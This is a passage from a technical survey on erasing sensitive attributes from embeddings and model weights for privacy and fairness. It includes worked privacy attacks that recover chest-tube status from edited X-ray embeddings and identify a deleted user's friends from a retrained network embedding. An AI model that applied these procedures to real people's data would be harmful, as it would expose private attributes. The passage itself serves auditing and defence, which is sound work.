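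The reason is easiest to see with mean projection, which makes the averages of the two groups coincide. Suppose that three patients with a tube have the values 3, −1 and −2 after the edit, and that both groups average 0. Without the first patient, the tube group's average becomes −1.5. The first patient's value is 4.5 away from that average but only 3 away from the other group's, so a classifier that assigns people to the nearest average will put this patient in the wrong group. Johansson proved that this happens to every person left out in this way, except anyone exactly at the average. An accuracy of 0% on a two-valued attribute is as useful to an attacker as 100%, because the attacker can reverse every answer. Someone who knew every patient's label but one could use this method to find the missing label.

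Johansson then ran INLP on product reviews labelled as positive or negative. After a few rounds, classifiers trained on part of the edited reviews scored far below 50% on the rest, and a review's nearest neighbour tended to have the opposite label. This suggested an attack that requires no labels. Anti-clustering divides items into groups whose members are as unlike one another as possible, and it often reconstructed the original two groups perfectly, especially when the vectors had many more dimensions than there were reviews. It doesn't reveal which group is positive, but an attacker who knew one review's label could work that out.

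The attack even worked on random vectors with unrelated labels, so the projection itself must have encoded the labels in the vectors. Standard measures can miss this leakage. With each round of INLP, the gap between the two groups' distributions, which density-matching erasers try to minimise, shrank while individual reviews became easier to sort by group. Johansson concluded that such methods "should not be viewed as privacy-preserving", and added that their inventors had not claimed they were.

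Johansson did not test LEACE, but the proof relies only on the averages being equal, so it also applies to LEACE when the custodian fits it to the released data. The danger is probably small for a hospital with 19,000 images embedded in 768 dimensions, and much larger for a clinic with 200 patients. The custodian can avoid it by fitting the eraser on people whose embeddings will not be released, but this brings back the sampling error, so small collections have no good option.

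Information about one person can also remain in other people's vectors. A network embedding gives each member of a social network a vector, which software can use to recommend new friends, for example. *Privacy Attacks on Network Embeddings* (Ellers, Cochez and colleagues, 2019) examines what happens when a user closes an account and the platform deletes that user's links and vector without retraining the rest. The attacker has the remaining network and the other users' old vectors.

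1. Train a new embedding on the remaining network, and compare the distances between all pairs of members with those in the old embedding. Distances involving the deleted user's friends tend to have changed more.
2. Remove another member, whose friends the attacker can see, retrain and record how the distances change. Repeat this for several members.
3. Train a classifier on these recorded changes to recognise the friends of a removed member, and apply it to the changes from the first step.

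In a sample of 2,000 Facebook users, an average of 6 of the attacker's 10 most likely candidates were the deleted user's real friends when the platform used an embedding method called HOPE, and 4 when it used node2vec. With HOPE, the average was more than 8 for well-connected users and about 1 for users with very few friends, who had fewer than ten to find. The attacker has to know the embedding method and its settings, and Ellers and colleagues tested only small networks and one deletion at a time. But they concluded that a platform has to retrain the embedding, or at least modify it substantially, to delete someone fully. Deleted users leave a trace in the other users' vectors because these methods fit all the vectors together. A fixed image model does not leave this kind of trace, because it computes each embedding from one X-ray alone.

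### What the permitted label already reveals

An attack on edited embeddings may succeed even if they don't leak the sensitive information, because an attacker can sometimes guess it from other facts. For example, doctors use chest tubes to treat collapsed lungs, so anyone who learns that a patient had a collapsed lung can guess that the patient had a tube. Jayaraman and Evans (2022) made this objection to earlier research on trained models in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* They argued that an attack should count as a leak from the model only to the extent that it does better than imputation, the statistical term for filling in a missing value from known ones.

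In one test, attackers had to name the 100 people in a set of Texas hospital records who were most likely to be Hispanic. Some attackers could only query a model trained on those records, while others could inspect its internal workings. The table gives the share of the 100 who really were Hispanic, which depends on how many other records from the same population the attacker had.

| Attacker | 5,000 other records | 50 other records |
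|---|---|---|
| Imputation, no access to the model | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| Queries to the model | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Access to the model's internals | 0.64 | 0.50 |

The model added almost nothing for an attacker who already knew the population well, but it doubled the success rate for one who knew little, mostly by revealing patterns in the population. A custodian should therefore not dismiss imputation as harmless, since a release can reveal the pattern that makes imputation possible.

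*The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) defines a task's fundamental leakage as whatever can be inferred from the task label alone. A representation that is useful for the task must reveal at least this much, which the people whose data it represents may not expect. For instance, in a collection of labelled face photographs, the label "attractive" had a correlation of −0.31 with the label "male", so a service that only rates attractiveness also obtains some information about gender.

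Stadler and colleagues also proved that no useful representation can limit the leakage of every attribute to this minimum. Suppose a representation lets someone guess the task label correctly 1.5 times as often as they would by always guessing the most common value. Then an attacker who already knows the task label can guess some attribute correctly at least 1.5 times as often with the representation as without it. The proof assumes that the right task label is never completely certain, which is realistic for subjective labels. It also counts any function of the input as an attribute, including ones nobody would care about, but the experiments found the effect for ordinary attributes too. When the researchers trained a model to suppress the attribute that leaked most, the leakage of another one increased. A custodian can therefore make promises only about attributes it has named and tested.

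He and colleagues turned these ideas into a test for one named attribute. They defined conditional leakage as anything the embedding reveals about the attribute among people with the same task label. In the chest X-ray case, the embedding leaks if it can be used to tell which patients had a tube, either among those with a collapsed lung or among those without one.

### The ceiling on imputation

The first step is to work out how well an attacker could do with the diagnosis alone. Let π₁ be the share of patients with a tube who have a collapsed lung, and π₀ the share among patients without a tube. Their difference, β = π₁ − π₀, measures how strongly the diagnosis and the tube go together. The attacker scores every patient with a collapsed lung as 1 and everyone else as 0. With ties counting as half, the result is

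AUROC = π₁(1 − π₀) + ½[π₁π₀ + (1 − π₁)(1 − π₀)] = ½ + (π₁ − π₀)/2 = 0.5 + β/2.

If β is negative, the attacker reverses the scores, so the general formula is 0.5 + |β|/2.

The 19,237 X-rays, a collection called CANDID-PTX, come from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. A collapsed lung appears in 3,196 of them, including 1,253 of the 1,423 that show a chest tube. This gives

- π₁ = 1,253 / 1,423 = 0.881
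- π₀ = (3,196 − 1,253) / (19,237 − 1,423) = 1,943 / 17,814 = 0.109
- β = 0.771, and 0.5 + 0.771/2 = 0.886.

An attacker who knows the diagnosis can therefore reach an AUROC of 0.886 without any embeddings. This is also the highest AUROC possible with embeddings that have no conditional leakage. With such embeddings, a patient's score depends on the tube only through the diagnosis, so if two patients have the same diagnosis, each is equally likely to score higher. Let A be the probability that a patient with a collapsed lung scores higher than one without, with ties counting as half. Over all pairs, the AUROC is 0.5 + β(A − 0.5), which cannot exceed 0.5 + |β|/2 because A lies between 0 and 1.

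A result above the ceiling therefore proves that the embeddings leak, but a result below it is inconclusive. A randomly chosen patient with a tube and a randomly chosen patient without one have the same diagnosis only about 20% of the time. The overall AUROC depends mainly on the other 80% of pairs, so an attack can do well within each diagnosis and still score below 0.886. To measure conditional leakage, He and colleagues compute the AUROC separately for each diagnosis and average the results, weighted by the number of pairs. Random guessing scores 0.5 on this measure, as does predicting from the diagnosis alone.

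### Why erasing across everyone conflicts with erasing within a diagnosis

LEACE makes the average embedding of patients with a tube equal to that of patients without one across the whole collection. It cannot also hide the tube among patients with the same diagnosis if the tube and the diagnosis are associated and a linear detector can still predict the diagnosis from the released embeddings.

A linear detector might give an average score of 1 to patients with a collapsed lung and 0 to the others, whether or not they have a tube. Its average would then be 0.88 for patients with a tube and 0.11 for those without, because collapsed lungs are more common among patients with a tube. Global guardedness requires these two averages to be equal. The eraser can equalize them by making the detector useless, or by changing the scores of patients with the same diagnosis according to whether they have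 a tube. If the gap between sick and healthy patients is d in both groups, patients with a tube have to score βd lower than patients with the same diagnosis and no tube, which is 77% of the gap in this example. This shift makes treated collapsed lungs hard to detect, and it also helps an attacker who knows the diagnosis infer whether the patient has a tube.

A stronger eraser does not solve this. Suppose that half of all patients have a collapsed lung and half have a tube, independently of each other, and that an eraser releases only the exclusive-or of diagnosis and tube, a single number that is 1 if exactly one of the two is present.

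| Collapsed lung | Chest tube | Released number |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 |
| no | yes | 1 |
| yes | no | 1 |
| yes | yes | 0 |

The released number is 1 for half of the patients with a tube and half of those without, so even the best nonlinear attacker can't learn from it alone whether a patient has a tube. But anyone who also knows the diagnosis can determine this with certainty. Diagnosis and tube are independent in this example. When they are associated, He and colleagues prove that conditional leakage is unavoidable if the edited embeddings are fully independent of the tube and still contain information about the diagnosis. The result also applies to the nonlinear erasers of Akbari and colleagues and Simai and colleagues, which are designed to achieve this independence.

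The alternative is to change what the eraser removes. The covariance between the embedding X and the tube label Z has three parts:

Cov(X, Z) = (1 − q)c₀ + q c₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(m₁ − m₀).

Here q is the share of patients with a collapsed lung, and c₁ and c₀ are the covariances among patients with and without one. In these two groups, the shares of patients who have a tube are ρ₁ = 39% and ρ₀ = 1%, and the average embeddings are m₁ and m₀. The last term is nonzero only because the diagnosis predicts the tube. LEACE makes the whole sum zero, but can leave c₀ and c₁ nonzero. Task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE) makes c₀ and c₁ zero and keeps the last term. It uses the same formula as LEACE with two label columns instead of one, and removes at most two directions. The custodian needs both labels to fit it, but can then apply it to any embedding without knowing the patient's diagnosis.

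### What happened with the chest X-rays

He and colleagues divided the patients into five parts and tested on each in turn. They used 80% of the remaining patients to fit the eraser and train the detectors that an honest recipient might build, and the other 20% to train the attackers. The attackers were a logistic regression and a small neural network, and the researchers used the result from whichever did better on validation data. For the test within diagnoses, the attackers also received the diagnosis. The embeddings came from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays. All figures in the table are AUROCs.

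| | Unedited | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on tube, all patients together | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Attack on tube, within diagnoses | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| The same, linear attacker only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Linear detector of collapsed lungs | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Nonlinear detector of collapsed lungs | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, the edited embeddings still clearly revealed treatment history. Within diagnoses, the attack scored 0.771 (95% interval 0.744 to 0.797), above the 0.578 threshold for a real leak. The researchers set that threshold by shuffling the tube labels in the attackers' training data to see how high a score chance could produce. On all patients together, the attack scored 0.804, well below the ceiling of 0.886. A custodian who compared only these last two numbers would wrongly conclude that the embeddings add nothing to what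 the diagnosis already reveals.

Testing all patients together would also lead a custodian to choose the wrong eraser. TC-LEACE scores 0.857 on that test and LEACE scores 0.804, so TC-LEACE looks worse, but only because it keeps the permitted link between diagnosis and tube. The two are practically equal when patients are tested within each diagnosis.

LEACE seriously damaged the linear detector, mostly through the predicted shift. On unedited embeddings, the detector's AUROC for distinguishing collapsed lungs from X-rays with neither condition was 0.949 for treated lungs and 0.886 for untreated ones. Treated lungs were probably easier to detect because detectors use the tube as a shortcut. After LEACE, the figures fell to 0.614 and 0.808, making treated lungs much harder to detect than untreated ones. With TC-LEACE, they were 0.887 and 0.854. The comparisons for untreated lungs involve no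 tubes, so preserving the shortcut does not explain all of TC-LEACE's advantage.

A custodian can estimate this damage before erasing anything. Assume that the detector's scores follow normal distributions with equal variance and that it works equally well for patients with and without a tube, with an AUROC of a in each group. For treated lungs against X-rays with neither condition, global guardedness then changes the AUROC to

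Φ((1 − β) Φ⁻¹(a)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With β = 0.77 and a = 0.886, this gives 0.61. That is very close to the measured 0.614, though partly by luck, because LEACE also changed the AUROCs within the groups. The researchers' full version of the estimate predicted that comparisons between patients with and without a tube would cost the detector 0.146 overall. The real loss was 0.128.

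The case for TC-LEACE is weaker if recipients use neural networks. LEACE lowered the nonlinear detector's performance by only 0.021, and TC-LEACE reduced that loss to 0.015. LEACE had prevented linear models from using the link between diagnosis and tube without really removing it. Neither eraser stopped the nonlinear attacker, so TC-LEACE makes the release more useful but not noticeably more private.

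Further, unplanned analyses help explain the remaining leakage. The researchers fitted the erasers to the released embeddings themselves. The linear attacker still scored 0.564 among patients without a collapsed lung and 0.530 among those with one after LEACE, but 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE. TC-LEACE thus removes the linear signal it targets, and its weaker results in the main experiment reflect sampling error. Only 170 X-rays in the collection show a tube without a collapsed lung, and about 100 of them were available for each estimate of a direction in 768 dimensions. When the erasers were fitted to the released embeddings, the neural network still scored 0.655 after TC-LEACE, compared with 0.740 after LEACE.

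Another defence, orthogonalisation, made it easier to infer whether a patient had a tube. It uses regression to estimate how the embeddings differ between patients with and without a tube, and subtracts this difference from each patient's embedding according to their own label. The neural network's score within diagnoses rose from 0.877 on unedited embeddings to 0.944, because the estimated difference includes the effect of the diagnosis. If patients with a tube differ from those without one by 1 overall, but by only 0.2 when they have the same diagnosis, subtracting 1 leaves a difference of −0.8, which is easier to detect than 0.2.

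### Faces, the failed hypothesis and the limits of the evidence

The CelebA tests covered many attribute pairs, but most associations were weak. The strongest association was between smiling and high cheekbones (|β| = 0.68), and a third of the pairs had |β| below 0.026. After LEACE, attackers who knew the task label reached an average AUROC of 0.860 to 0.900 within task groups. LEACE left 91.5% to 97.3% of the original conditional leakage in place.

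The researchers predicted that TC-LEACE would do less damage than LEACE to linear detectors in comparisons between people with and without the sensitive attribute, but these data did not confirm this. Although the average loss was lower with TC-LEACE (0.004 to 0.007) than with LEACE (0.011 to 0.014), the planned correction for running twelve tests raised the p-values from a range of 0.014 to 0.039 to a range of 0.056 to 0.109, above the limit of 0.05. In the third of task and attribute pairs with the strongest associations, TC-LEACE avoided about two thirds of the loss. In the third with the weakest, it did slightly more damage than LEACE, presumably because it removes two directions instead of one. TC-LEACE is therefore worth using when the task and the attribute are strongly associated, but has little benefit otherwise.

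The medical evidence is limited to one task and one attribute at one hospital, and the researchers explored the data before fixing their hypotheses. In each run, the attackers' validation data contained at most nine X-rays with a tube but no collapsed lung. That was too few to choose the best attacker within diagnoses, so the researchers chose by overall performance, which may have understated the leakage. With embeddings from two other image models, the neural network alone scored 0.723 and 0.731 after LEACE, but the chosen attackers scored 0.671 and 0.648. The study considered only attributes and tasks with two values and tested only linear erasers. Nobody has yet shown that a nonlinear eraser aimed at conditional leakage would stop the attacks that succeeded here.

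### The order in which to run the tests

He and colleagues advise custodians to audit within task groups and to estimate what would be lost by erasing before they do it. This advice and the other findings suggest the following order, starting with the easy tests that could rule out a release.

1. Calculate the imputation ceiling from the labels. If the ceiling is already unacceptable, no eraser can help as long as recipients receive the task label or can predict it well. The custodian has to permit a different task or withhold the data.
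2. Split the data by person, so that no one appears in more than one of the sets for fitting the eraser, training the attackers and testing. In a small collection, fit the eraser on people whose embeddings will stay private.
3. Attack the unedited embeddings within each task group, and use them to estimate what global erasure would cost. This shows how much there is to remove and whether the association is strong enough to justify TC-LEACE.
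4. Fit the eraser and run a linear probe on the fitting data. For an eraser that promises global guardedness, a result other than 0.5 means there is a mistake in the software. A result of 0.5 is no evidence of privacy.
5. Attack the edited embeddings of new people with linear and nonlinear classifiers that also receive the task label. Report each task group separately, because an average can hide a group in which the attack succeeds, and compare the results with those for shuffled labels. If the nonlinear attack succeeds, the custodian needs a different eraser or protection of another kind, such as restricted access.
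6. Run the attack without the task label and compare it with the ceiling. Only a result above the ceiling is informative.
7. Examine the exact set of vectors that will go out. Accuracy far below chance, neighbours that mostly have opposite labels, or an anti-clustering result that matches the true groups all mean that the edit has written the attribute into the arrangement.
8. Repeat the attacks for other sensitive attributes, because suppressing one can expose another, and test whether a second record of the same person leads to that person's embedding.
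9. Measure how well the permitted task still works with the kinds of model that recipients will use, separately for people with and without the attribute. In the chest X-rays, the overall figure for the linear detector after LEACE was 0.731, but for treated patients it was 0.614.

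## Fairness: removing an attribute from decisions about people

Fairness requires that an attribute not affect the decision, even if people can still infer it from the edited embeddings, which erasure for privacy has to prevent. An employer may know from applicants' names which of them are women and can still treat them fairly if this doesn't affect whom it hires. Deleting the column that records sex isn't enough, because an embedding of a CV usually reflects the applicant's sex anyway, and a model trained on past decisions may use that information even if nobody intended it to.

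The employer also controls the hiring model, so a linear eraser may be enough if that model is linear. But an attribute can "make no difference" in more than one sense, and an edit that achieves one can hinder another.

### Demographic parity and equalized odds

Demographic parity requires a decision to favour the same share of each group. Equalized odds requires that share to be the same across groups among people who merit a favourable decision, and also among those who do not. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for jobs, and 40 of the women and 60 of the men are qualified. Hiring all the qualified applicants and no one else satisfies equalized odds but violates demographic parity, because 40% of the women and 60% of the men are hired.

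| Applicants | Hired under rule A | Hired under rule B |
|---|---|---|
| 40 qualified women | 32 (80%) | 32 (80%) |
| 60 unqualified women | 18 (30%) | 18 (30%) |
| 60 qualified men | 48 (80%) | 42 (70%) |
| 40 unqualified men | 12 (30%) | 8 (20%) |
| All women | 50% | 50% |
| All men | 60% | 50% |

Rule A satisfies equalized odds but not demographic parity. Rule B satisfies demographic parity, but a qualified man is less likely to be hired than a qualified woman. No useful rule could satisfy both here. If a rule hires a share t of the qualified and a share f of the unqualified in both groups, the overall hiring rates differ by (t − f) times the difference in the share who are qualified. Under rule A, this is (0.8 − 0.3) × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.1. It is zero only if the same share of each group is qualified or the rule hires qualified and unqualified people at the same rate.

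Equalized odds depends on the label "qualified" being right. If the label comes from managers who underrated women, a model can satisfy equalized odds and still repeat their mistakes. Demographic parity doesn't need this label, but it corrects for every difference between the groups, including real differences in training or experience.

### What linear guardedness guarantees about a decision

Erasing sex across all applicants aims at demographic parity. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* examines whether a linear classifier trained on the edited embeddings actually achieves it. For yes-or-no decisions, the answer is largely positive. Suppose half of the applicants are women, and no linear classifier can guess an applicant's sex with an accuracy above 0.5 + ε. A linear hiring model is itself such a classifier if we read "yes" as "man" and "no" as "woman". Its accuracy at guessing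 sex is

½ P(yes | man) + ½ P(no | woman) = ½ + ½ [P(yes | man) − P(yes | woman)],

so the hiring rates of men and women can differ by at most 2ε. If the best linear guess is right 52% of the time, the rates differ by at most 4 percentage points. This holds however unevenly qualifications are spread between men and women. But it limits only the overall rates, so equally qualified men and women may still have different chances.

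The argument also depends on the eraser limiting the accuracy of linear classifiers, which LEACE doesn't guarantee. LEACE only makes the group averages equal, and a linear score can still rank people by sex when men and women have the same average score. An employer should therefore compare hiring rates for men and women at the threshold it will use.

To test the theory, the researchers used RLACE to remove gender from BERT embeddings of the Bias in Bios biographies. They then trained linear classifiers to distinguish the two professions in each of 15 randomly chosen pairs. The predicted professions revealed little about gender. Classifiers trained to reveal gender through a yes-or-no output revealed more, because RLACE had not fully removed it from new biographies.

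The guarantee fails when a model chooses among more than two outcomes. Suppose an employer assigns applicants to four departments using embeddings of two numbers, x₁ and x₂. The two numbers have the same sign for women and opposite signs for men, with all four sign combinations equally common and equally spread out. No straight line separates the sexes. But a linear model can score the departments as x₁ + x₂, −x₁ + x₂, −x₁ − x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and assign each applicant to the one with the highest score. The first and third departments then receive only women, and the second and fourth only men. This happens even though each score has the same average for both sexes, because picking the highest score is not a linear operation.

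On the real biographies, classifiers with four to eight possible outputs recovered almost all the information about gender. However, the researchers had trained the classifiers to do this, and the outputs no longer corresponded to professions. The experiment therefore shows that a linear model can leak an erased attribute, but not that an ordinary occupation classifier would leak as much.

### How much erasure narrows the gaps

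Fairness studies often measure the true positive rate, the share of people in a class whom the model correctly assigns to it. If a model recognises 80% of male surgeons and 60% of female surgeons, the gap for surgeons is 20 percentage points. When there are only two classes, equalized odds means that the groups have equal true positive rates for both classes.

*KINDER* (Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) compares several erasers on this measure, removing gender from the biographies and dialect from Moji, a collection of tweets labelled by sentiment. The paper's own method, also called KINDER, computes cosines of many random combinations of an embedding's numbers, then removes the directions along which the groups' averages of these cosines differ. This extends mean projection to some nonlinear patterns. The table gives accuracy in per cent and gaps in percentage points. The typical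 gap is the root mean square of the gaps over all classes, which gives extra weight to large gaps.

| Eraser | Biographies: accuracy | Typical gap | Worst gap | Tweets: accuracy | Typical gap | Worst gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.9 | 16.2 | 47.3 | 80.1 | 17.5 | 25.6 |
| INLP | 80.7 | 14.9 | 45.5 | 79.8 | 17.9 | 25.3 |
| RLACE | 79.8 | 14.8 | 46.8 | 79.1 | 16.9 | 23.9 |
| LEACE | 80.7 | 14.5 | 45.2 | 79.9 | 18.6 | 26.3 |
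| KINDER | 81.9 | 15.2 | 41.5 | 79.2 | 14.1 | 16.7 |

LEACE barely narrowed the gaps between men and women, and it widened those between dialects. LEACE equalises averages across everyone, while these gaps compare people in the same class, which helps explain the result. Closing the gaps requires removing the attribute's influence within each class, which is also where conditional leakage occurs. TC-LEACE, which equalises averages within classes, is a more natural choice for equalized odds. KINDER did best on the tweets but still left a gap of more than 40 points in one occupation.

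Erasure worked much better for outlining structures in medical images, where the largest disparities were between combinations of race, gender and ethnicity. LEACE reduced the gap in boundary error between these subgroups from 30.7 to 6.0, and KINDER reduced it to 5.4. The outlines also became more accurate overall. Success on one task is therefore poor evidence of success on another, so an employer would need to measure the gaps in its own decisions.

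### SPLINCE: keeping the link to the task

An eraser can also damage information that the decision legitimately needs. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLINCE to limit this damage. Let c be the covariance between the embedding and the attribute, and t the covariance between the embedding and the task label, such as "qualified". LEACE uses the smallest edit P for which Pc = 0. SPLINCE also requires Pt = t, so the edit leaves the embedding's covariance with the task label unchanged.

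The two-number example used earlier for LEACE shows the difference. The numbers x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variances 4 and 1, and c = (0.4, 0.2). Suppose the task label varies only with x₁, so t = (0.4, 0).

| Eraser | Edited embedding | Covariance of its first number with the task label | Expected squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (x₁, x₂) | 0.4 | 0 |
| LEACE | (x₁ − 2x₂) × (0.5, −0.25) | 0.2 | 2.5 |
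| Mean projection | (x₁ − 2x₂) × (0.2, −0.4) | 0.08 | 3.4 |
| SPLINCE | (x₁ − 2x₂) × (1, 0) | 0.4 | 5 |

Suppose an existing hiring model uses the first number as its score. LEACE halves the covariance between that score and being qualified, while SPLINCE preserves it but moves the embeddings further. SPLINCE still makes the score less accurate, because it raises the score's variance from 4 to 8. If half of the applicants are qualified, the score's correlation with being qualified falls from 0.40 to 0.28.

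The advantage disappears if the employer retrains a linear model on the edited embeddings without regularization (a penalty on large weights). All three erasers in the table output fixed multiples of the same quantity, x₁ − 2x₂, and a retrained model can undo any difference in scale by changing its weights. The same is true in higher dimensions. A linear model with weights w gives an edited embedding the score w · Px, which equals (Pᵀw) · x, where Pᵀ is P with its rows and columns swapped. For any eraser that removes only the direction c, the possible values of Pᵀw are exactly the vectors at right angles to c. A linear model can therefore produce the same set of scores after LEACE, mean projection or SPLINCE, and training without regularization finds the same best scores in each case.

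SPLINCE can make a difference when the last layer stays fixed, as when a developer edits an inner layer of a large model and leaves the rest unchanged. It can also make a difference when regularization penalizes some weights more than others. An employer who trains a small classifier on edited CVs can often avoid both situations by retraining without a penalty, if there is enough data to do so safely.

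SPLINCE cannot help if c and t point the same way, because no matrix can then remove one and keep the other. If they point in almost the same direction, the edit becomes very large. SPLINCE also does not resolve the conflict between the two fairness criteria. When sex and qualification are associated, it equalises the overall averages but creates a difference between equally qualified men and women, as LEACE did with treated and untreated patients.

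### The sensitive labels an eraser needs

All these erasers need examples labelled with the attribute to be removed. To stop a model from using sex, for example, an employer first has to know the sex of some applicants. Even a small labelled sample can be a problem, because many organisations have never collected such labels and some may not be allowed to. Guessing the labels from names would create new sensitive data, with errors that the eraser would learn.

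In *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) present H-SAL, a version of SAL that replaces each person's attribute label with an embedding of text they wrote about themselves. H-SAL removes the directions in which the main embedding varies most strongly with the self-description embedding. A self-description that mentions a home town, a job title or a native language can therefore guide the removal of several attributes at once, without anyone naming them.

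This works only if the attribute shows up in both texts and in overlapping ways. The researchers derived a lower bound for three quantities with non-negative correlations. If a feature of the main text has correlation a with the attribute, and the attribute has correlation b with a feature of the self-description, then the two features have a correlation of at least

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)),

or at least 0 if this is negative. With a = b = 0.9, the features must have a correlation of at least 0.62, so H-SAL has something to find. With a = b = 0.7, the bound is 0. In general it is positive only when a² + b² exceeds 1. Weaker links may still be useful in practice, but the mathematics does not guarantee it.

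The researchers built a benchmark from the public data dumps of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. The task was to predict from a question's title and an answer's text whether the answer scored at least 2 or 3 points, depending on the site. They examined four sites (Stack Overflow, Mathematics, Super User and English) and five attributes of the person answering: gender, country, reputation, activity level, and a group based on similar display names. About 90% of the users they considered had a usable self-description. No user appeared in both the training and the test data.

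To measure disparity, the researchers compared true positive rates between groups, separately for helpful and unhelpful answers, and combined the two results. For attributes with two groups, a disparity of zero means equalized odds holds. The table shows some results, averaged over three language models. Each cell gives the disparity in percentage points, with accuracy in brackets.

| Site and attribute | No erasure | SAL, with labels | H-SAL, no labels |
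|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow, country | 11.5 (67.4%) | 3.4 (66.8%) | 2.0 (65.1%) |
| Mathematics, country | 9.7 (61.0%) | 7.1 (60.9%) | 4.2 (57.1%) |
| Mathematics, reputation | 11.8 (64.0%) | 1.8 (62.7%) | 1.7 (62.1%) |
| English, activity | 9.6 (63.6%) | 3.6 (62.2%) | 6.5 (61.7%) |
| Super User, gender | 11.6 (58.8%) | 11.6 (59.1%) | 10.4 (58.1%) |

H-SAL reduced the disparity in 19 of the 20 combinations of site and attribute. The exception was gender on Stack Overflow, where the disparity rose from 0.3 to 1.5 points. In 13 combinations, H-SAL left a smaller disparity than SAL, even though SAL used the true labels. Removing randomly chosen directions changed little, so the improvement came from removing the directions H-SAL found.

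Removal reduced accuracy by 0.7 to 3.9 points. This loss is larger than it seems because half of the answers were helpful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On the Mathematics site, removing information about country reduced accuracy from 61.0% to 57.1%, and the model lost about a third of its advantage over guessing. A model that predicts almost at random also has small disparities, so part of the apparent gain in fairness may come from the model becoming less accurate.

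H-SAL also had some advantage in the comparison with SAL, because it removed 50 directions while SAL removed only as many as there were groups. When H-SAL removed five, the disparity by reputation on the Mathematics site was 3.8 points, compared with 1.8 for SAL. The evidence on gender is weak regardless of how many directions are removed. On the English site, H-SAL reduced the disparity from 9.9 to 9.5 points, but the 95% interval for the 9.5 figure runs from 3.2 to 18.8.

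H-SAL doesn't need attribute labels to fit the eraser, but Shao and colleagues still needed them to check whether the disparities had shrunk. For gender, they had to infer the labels by matching display names to lists of baby names from England and Wales. An organisation without attribute labels can run H-SAL and measure the loss of accuracy, but it can't tell whether its decisions have become fairer. Collecting labels from a small group of volunteers and using them only for testing would be safer.

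### Using a self-description for another purpose

People write profiles on question-and-answer sites to introduce themselves to other members. They might mention an employer, a degree or where they grew up, and probably don't expect a company to use this text to adjust a ranking model. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that profiles can contain personal information and that even aggregate analysis requires care.

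There is a reasonable case for this use, because the profiles are public and H-SAL doesn't assign an attribute to anyone. It reduces all the profiles to a set of directions, and the platform can apply the resulting eraser to new answers without any profiles. The writers may also benefit if the model stops favouring answers from certain countries. The case is strongest when the platform that hosts the profiles uses them to correct how it treats those same members.

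But publishing a text doesn't mean agreeing to every use of it. H-SAL uses the whole profile, so if someone mentions an illness or a religion, that becomes part of the data even though nobody decided it was needed. Members with empty profiles have no influence on what the eraser removes, yet the platform applies it to their answers too. The directions that H-SAL finds could also help someone profile users, a misuse its developers warn against. A platform could meet some of these objections by telling members about the new use, letting them withhold their profiles, and deleting the profile embeddings after fitting. An outside company that copies the profiles to train a hiring model has a much weaker case, because the people who wrote them gain nothing and have no practical way to object.

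### Letting each person choose what to hide

An earlier proposal gave users this choice. Bose and Hamilton (2019), in *Compositional Fairness Constraints for Graph Embeddings*, imagined a button labelled "Please ignore my gender when recommending movies". They assumed that someone who presses it expects the same recommendations regardless of gender. A recommender system may have to score millions of user-film pairs, so checking each score is impractical. But if each score depends on the user only through the user's embedding, making the embedding independent of gender makes all the scores independent of it.

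Bose and Hamilton trained one filter for each attribute, a small neural network that takes an embedding and returns an edited one. If a user wants to hide several attributes, the system averages the outputs of their filters. This would fail if the filters were trained separately, because the output of the gender filter could still contain age. The researchers therefore trained the filters together. At each training step, they drew a random set of attributes and trained the filters against classifiers that tried to predict those attributes from the average. Ten attributes allow 1,024 sets, too many to train on each one thoroughly. In a test on Reddit data, the filters protected sets not used in training almost as well as the others.

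They also tested the filters on a million film ratings from 6,040 users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site. A newly trained classifier's AUROC for gender fell from 0.712 to 0.511, close to guessing. Its scores for age and occupation fell slightly below those for always naming the most common group. The predicted ratings for men and women also moved much closer together, which is the result that matters for demographic parity. But the typical error in predicting a rating rose by about 17%, from 0.865 to 1.01 stars. In a database of general facts, where the attributes to hide were closely tied to the facts the model had to predict, the filters removed much less information and hurt predictions more. The correct answer's average rank fell from 285th to 542nd, and a classifier could still predict the attributes with an AUROC of about 0.8.

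Letting users choose whether a system ignores their gender also affects fairness. Bose and Hamilton pointed out that women might choose to hide their gender more often than men, which could create new inequalities. Since the filters make recommendations less accurate, women would then get worse recommendations on average. The choice is also less private than it appears, because the system can learn to ignore gender only if enough users have disclosed theirs.

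## Removing people, styles and topics from models that generate

An image generator that can reproduce someone's face from their name computes new representations for every prompt, so editing stored embeddings doesn't stop it. Those representations depend on the generator's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Developers who want to remove a person's likeness, an artist's style or a body of knowledge therefore edit the weights. After an attribute is erased from embeddings, nobody should be able to predict it from them. An edited generator only has to stop producing the unwanted content and still produce everything else, which it can do even if traces of the content remain inside it.

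### Redirecting a name in an image generator

In generators such as Stable Diffusion, a text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, and weight matrices turn these into signals that steer the image. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, analyse an earlier method, Unified Concept Editing (UCE), that rewrites such a matrix with a single formula. Let W₀ be the original matrix, c the vector of the concept to remove, c* the vector of a harmless substitute, and p₁ to pₘ the vectors of concepts to keep. UCE chooses the matrix W that minimises

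‖Wc − W₀c*‖² + Σ ‖Wpⱼ − W₀pⱼ‖².

The first term makes the unwanted name act like the substitute, and the sum keeps the other concepts as they were. The solution is

W = (W₀c*cᵀ + Σ W₀pⱼpⱼᵀ)(ccᵀ + Σ pⱼpⱼᵀ)⁻¹.

*SPEED* (2025) applies another formula-based edit to 100 celebrities, including Barack Obama and Angelina Jolie, and maps each name to "person".

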